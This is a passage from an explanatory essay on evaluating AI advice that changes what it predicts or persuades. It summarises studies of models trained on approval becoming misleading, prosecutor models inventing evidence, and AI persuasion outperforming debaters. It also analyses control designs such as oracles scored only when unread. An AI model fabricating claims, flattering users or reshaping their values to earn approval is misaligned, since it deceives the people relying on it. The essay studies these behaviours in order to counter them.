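| Patients with a good outlook | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |

Better accuracy is bad news in half the rows.

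They also prove that if a model's probabilities match the observed frequencies both before and after a hospital starts using it, the model has changed nothing and was useless for deciding whom to treat. If using a model saves lives, some of its predictions should turn out wrong.

These results come from mathematics and simulation, so they don't show how many hospitals have made this mistake. But doctors do use prognostic scores this way in small-cell lung cancer, partly to avoid overtreating patients who seem likely to die soon.

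### Persuading the judge

Deaths don't depend on what anyone thinks of the model. Much AI output has no such independent outcome to check it against, so people judge it by whether they find it convincing.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing. They used rewards that imitated human approval to train small models, now long out of date, to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. In one version of the reading task, people accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% after, although the models' accuracy had barely improved. For programs, their acceptance of wrong answers rose by 18 percentage points. The judges had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

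These famous numbers may be largely an artefact. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claim.

Newer work supports a narrower version of this claim. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Boyi Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Each trial came with a fixed list of evidence. The prosecutor had three turns to persuade a juror, played by another AI model, and its reward was essentially the increase in the juror's belief that the defendant was guilty.

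Against a juror who started at 10%, the prosecutors went from inventing about one claim per trial to more than six. They also invented more when selling houses or giving nutrition advice, tasks they hadn't been trained for. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in belief, but the reward did not distinguish them from lying. Wei and colleagues got the best results by combining guidance on acceptable methods, a few honest demonstrations and a penalty for misconduct. An AI auditor could apply that penalty because it had the list of evidence, whereas a hospital board has no complete list of facts about mergers.

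The juror was an AI, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have believed the fabrications. AI judges can be swayed after giving a verdict. In *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026), an appeal to authority cut their agreement with human preferences from 67% to 48% in one test, but by only about 3 percentage points in a more balanced one.

People tend to prefer answers that match what they already believe, according to research summarised in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

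### How persuasive AI is in conversation

AI models can now change people's minds better than experts can, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and could win cash prizes. Each debater or model chatted with members of the public about a British policy question. The AI models moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than the debaters did. In a separate test, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had chatted with an AI gave 21 pence more than a comparison group, while those who had chatted with professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more than that group.

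The AI models seem to have won mainly by saying more. They wrote 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters with extra coaching.

People's sense that a persuader had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of its claims that were false. False claims were also as closely associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. These are the most worrying results for anyone hoping that people can judge AI advice by talking to the adviser.

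Among people contacted again after five to ten months, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That limits the damage to public opinion, but it doesn't protect a board that votes on a merger the day after the conversation.

Covert persuasion in everyday use appears to be much weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, the chatbot argued against some participants' views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Other participants had an ordinary chatbot, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

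| | Change in attitude, in standard deviations | Change in support for a $1,500 monthly income, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

The covert effect on attitudes was barely distinguishable from zero, and the 1-point change in support was not distinguishable from zero. One reason is that basic income seldom came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to the platform, 40% of the covert group never saw it mentioned. If the whole effect fell on the other 60%, it would still be only about 0.06 standard deviations for them.

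This is reassuring about chatbots that slip political opinions into conversations about recipes, but less so about advice. Someone who asks an AI model whether to merge two hospitals has raised the subject and wants to hear the arguments, which is much closer to the open conversation.

### Advice that changes what a person wants

Advice that changes a person's values is much harder to check than a factual claim. If a chatbot convinces a customer that a television has 8K resolution, a product table can show that it doesn't. This is why feedback after the purchase helped the shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study.

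Suppose a lawyer asks an AI model whether to retrain as a gardener. She cares a good deal about money and status. As a gardener she would gradually come to care more about being outdoors and having free evenings. Her ratings of the two careers, out of 10, depend on which values she uses:

| Values she uses | Law | Gardening |
|---|---|---|
| The ones she has now, and would keep as a lawyer | 7 | 4 |
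| The ones she would have as a gardener | 3 | 8 |

Suppose a lawyer asks a model whether to stay in law or retrain. Whichever it recommends, she will later say that it was right. As with forecasts of a bank run, two contradictory answers can each come true. Even if she would rate one choice 8 and the other 7, comparing the ratings wouldn't settle which advice was better, because she would be using a different scale each time.

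The case for judging by her later values is that she will know by then what gardening is like, whereas now she is guessing. People who take up the piano, move abroad or have children often say they couldn't have understood the appeal beforehand. If only earlier values counted, a statistics course that gave a bored student a love of statistics would be a failure.

If people's later approval is enough to show that advice was good, an adviser can succeed by making people easier to please. Uesato and colleagues' imaginary assistant did this by nudging users towards preferences it could satisfy more easily. An adviser could recommend almost any career and then spend a year persuading the client to like it. Paying the adviser according to the client's satisfaction would make this worse.

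It helps to ask how the change came about. If the lawyer comes to value free evenings because she has had some, her new opinion draws on information that her old one lacked, which isn't true if she values them because the model told her every day that ambitious people are unhappy. The model can't always avoid influencing her, because sometimes every possible answer changes what happens, as Chan notes about forecasts. But we can require it to tell her before she decides that gardeners tend to lose interest in money, and to ask whether she would welcome that.

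Her present values should probably decide whether the adviser may try to change them, because any other rule lets the adviser create its own permission by changing them. Her later experience should count as evidence about what the work is like. One case remains hard, in which she refuses the change beforehand but would have been grateful for it afterwards, because no later event can show whether the refusal or the gratitude was right.

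### Forecasts for each response

Forecasters can keep a forecast from affecting its own accuracy by predicting the outcome of each possible response separately. In the Covid-19 example, every forecast of a single outcome was wrong. But a pair of forecasts that predicts a wave without distancing and no wave with it is right whatever the government does after reading it. Climate scientists similarly forecast temperatures for several levels of pollution.

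This works if the forecast affects the event only through the response it names. If frightened people stay at home after reading about a wave, without a government order, the second half of the pair may be false. Boeken and colleagues prove that, when we know only which things can influence which, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the stated conditions block every route from the forecast to the event. This approach doesn't help with a bank run, because the forecast affects the event through depositors' withdrawals, and it is true but useless to say that "if everybody withdraws their money, there will be a run".

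Conditional forecasts also need a score, and ordinary proper rules still reward the adviser for steering the choice towards a predictable option. If there are many similar cases, Boeken and colleagues can remove the reward for predictability. Suppose the petrol model publishes the same forecast in n similar towns. Its penalty is

(share of towns with a shortage − forecast)² − share × (1 − share) ÷ (n − 1)

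The second term subtracts the amount that chance alone is expected to add to the penalty. If the model forecasts 35% for 100 towns and 45 of them run dry, the penalty is 0.01 − 0.0025 = 0.0075. On average, the penalty is now 0.0014 for a forecast of 35% and zero for the honest forecast of 40%, so the model no longer gains by lying.

The formula needs at least two towns, and in practice many more. It also gives every fixed point the same perfect score, so it would make the newspaper honest about bank runs but give it no reason to prefer 10% to 90%.

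Boeken and colleagues also show that a decision-maker who pays the adviser a share of the benefit can add a small bonus for accuracy. This works provided that someone knows, before hearing the advice, a minimum amount by which the best option beats every other, and that the bonus is too small to make up the difference.

### Forecasts scored only when nobody reads them

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, remove the influence altogether. Each time the model makes a forecast, a random draw decides what happens to it:

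- Usually people read the forecast, and the model gets no reward, however things turn out.
- Occasionally nobody reads it. An automatic system keeps it hidden, waits for the event and then scores it with a proper scoring rule.

The model is rewarded only when its forecast can't affect anything, so manipulating its readers can't increase its reward. Its best policy is to predict what would happen if nobody saw the forecast.

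That is honest, but it gives the chance of a shortage if no forecast were published. Suppose that chance is 30% for a petrol shortage. The model forecasts 30%, people read it, and the true chance becomes 37.5%. This 7.5-point error is twice as large as the dishonest model's deliberate error.

Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same thing in a small experiment. They trained a simple network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. The network's predictions became almost perfect when nobody read them but stayed wrong when people did.

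Predicting what would happen if nobody read the output is better suited to warnings than to forecasts on which people want to base exact plans. People read a warning to learn what will happen if nobody acts, so "There will be a wave if nobody acts on this" is useful however much they then do to prevent it.

Hiding a forecast to test it has practical limits. Nobody can use the forecast while it is hidden, so whoever decides on a single bank rescue must do so without the model's advice. Asking a second model the same question spoils the test, because people may act on the second answer and the first model can predict that. A hidden forecast also needs an outcome to be checked against, so a forecast about whether a treatment works can be checked only if somebody tries the treatment without having read the forecast.

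*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a version in which the model plans as if its forecasts will go unread, so nobody has to withhold a real one. The forecast then depends on how well the model represents that situation. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that the safety of such designs depends on exactly which hypothetical world the model considers, and that some designs nobody knows how to build would be safer than the ones people can build.

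### People who did not get the advice

A comparison group can reveal harm that a model's accuracy doesn't show. If the cancer hospital had given the model to a random half of its doctors, it could have compared deaths among the two groups' patients. If 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours survived in one group and 20% in the other, about 80 such patients per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. This would measure the effect of using the model, which is separate from how well it predicts.

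The same design can measure changes in attitudes or values. Velez and colleagues could detect a tiny effect because about 1,400 people in the final survey had used a chatbot that looked the same but lacked the hidden instruction. A company with an AI career adviser could give some clients the adviser and others a plain list of facts about each job, then ask both groups a year later what they want from work. If the advised clients care much less about money than the others, even among those who chose the same job, the adviser has probably changed their values. The comparison wouldn't show whether the change was good for them.

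Comparison groups are hard to keep separate. Drivers who haven't read the petrol forecast still see the queues it causes. A forecast about one bank reaches all its depositors, and there is no identical bank to use as a comparison. If nearly everyone comes to use the same few AI models, there may eventually be no group whose opinions the models haven't influenced.

### Judges who have not heard the argument

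When opinion is the only test of advice, it can at least come from people who haven't talked to the adviser. Suppose an AI model advises a school on how to teach and also suggests which test scores should count as success. The school can choose its tests before it asks for advice, and have teachers from elsewhere mark the work without knowing which classes followed the model's plan.

Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest something similar for choosing research projects. A funder pays for the project the AI recommends and another picked at random from the same list, then rewards the AI according to how much better its choice did. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow the assessment to be entirely subjective. In that case, the assessors shouldn't know which project the AI chose, because the AI's reputation could determine the result.

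A more drastic precaution is to limit what the adviser can say. In another of Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs, the model can only pick an answer from a short list that people have approved. A model that can answer only "merge" or "don't merge" can't overwhelm a board with claims. But it also can't give its reasons, and for a merger the reasons are most of what the board can check. Limiting the model to a few short messages, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, lets it give reasons but removes much of the advantage it gets from volume.

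Judges can't be misled by an argument they haven't heard, but they also can't learn from it if it is sound. If the model has found a real flaw in how hospitals measure quality, a panel that hasn't heard about it will keep using the flawed measure and mark the model down.

The boards could use two panels. One reads the model's full argument, and the other sees only the evidence, collected by somebody who hasn't read the argument. Suppose 80% of the first panel and 50% of the second favour merging. The gap shows how much the argument moved people, and fact-checkers can go through the claims that moved them. If those claims are false, the boards should go with the second panel. If they are true and the second panel missed them, the first panel has probably learned something. But if the panels agree on every fact, and the argument has only persuaded the first panel that shorter waiting lists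 matter less than it had thought, the fact-checkers have no disputed claim to check.
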